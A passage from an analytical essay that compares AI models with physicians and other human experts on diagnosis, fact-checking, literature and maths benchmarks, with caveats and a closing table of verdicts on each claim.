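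Consulting colleagues might have made a larger difference. A generalist who suspects a rare cancer refers the patient to an oncologist, and Nori and colleagues ask whether AI should be compared with individual physicians or "entire hospital-like teams". The physicians in their study made 764 diagnoses of 56 cases, nearly 14 per case. If every case were equally hard and the physicians' errors were independent, at least one of the 14 would have been right 95% of the time. Neither assumption is realistic, so the share of cases that at least one physician diagnosed correctly is surely lower, but it could still be several times the physicians' individual average of 19.9%.

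A model can't get more cases right on this test than real hospitals did. The journal publishes a case of this kind after doctors have confirmed the diagnosis, so a team of specialists eventually worked out every answer in the key. A model can still reach those answers faster or more cheaply.

King and Nori conclude that AI shows clinical reasoning that in many respects exceeds that of "any individual physician". The study supports this for generalists across a wide range of hard cases, which is again an easy comparison for AI because it tests breadth. The study included no specialists, so it doesn't show that MAI-DxO would beat a neurologist on the neurology cases.

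Nori and colleagues also warn that their cases don't resemble everyday clinical practice and include no healthy patients. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) came closer to everyday medicine, comparing physicians with several models on 149 primary-care cases. On a scale of 0 to 100, physicians scored 66.9 for their choice of tests and 61.2 for initial treatment, while Claude Opus scored 90.3 and 86.6. The scales differ from Microsoft's, but the physicians were evidently much closer to the models on these cases than on the journal's cases.

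### The four verdicts

An empty cell means nobody has measured that condition. The crowd workers' score is in the column for people with references, on the assumption that the workers could look things up.

| Claim | Model | One person from memory | One person with references | Team with references | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath contest, 2025 | 22% | | | 19% average, 35% pooled | Level with the average team and behind the pooled score; models of 2026 are far ahead of both |
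| SAFE, fact-checking | Right in 76 of 100 disagreements | | Crowd workers: right in at most 24 of 100 | | Better than crowd workers; untested against professionals |
| PaperQA2, biology literature | 66.0% of all questions, 85.2% of those attempted | | Biologists: 67.7% of all questions, 73.8% of those attempted | | Level on right answers, with about half as many wrong ones |
| MAI-DxO, diagnosis | 79.9% to 85.5% | Generalists: 19.9% average, 41% best | | | Far better than a generalist from memory; probably better than one with references; untested against specialists or teams |
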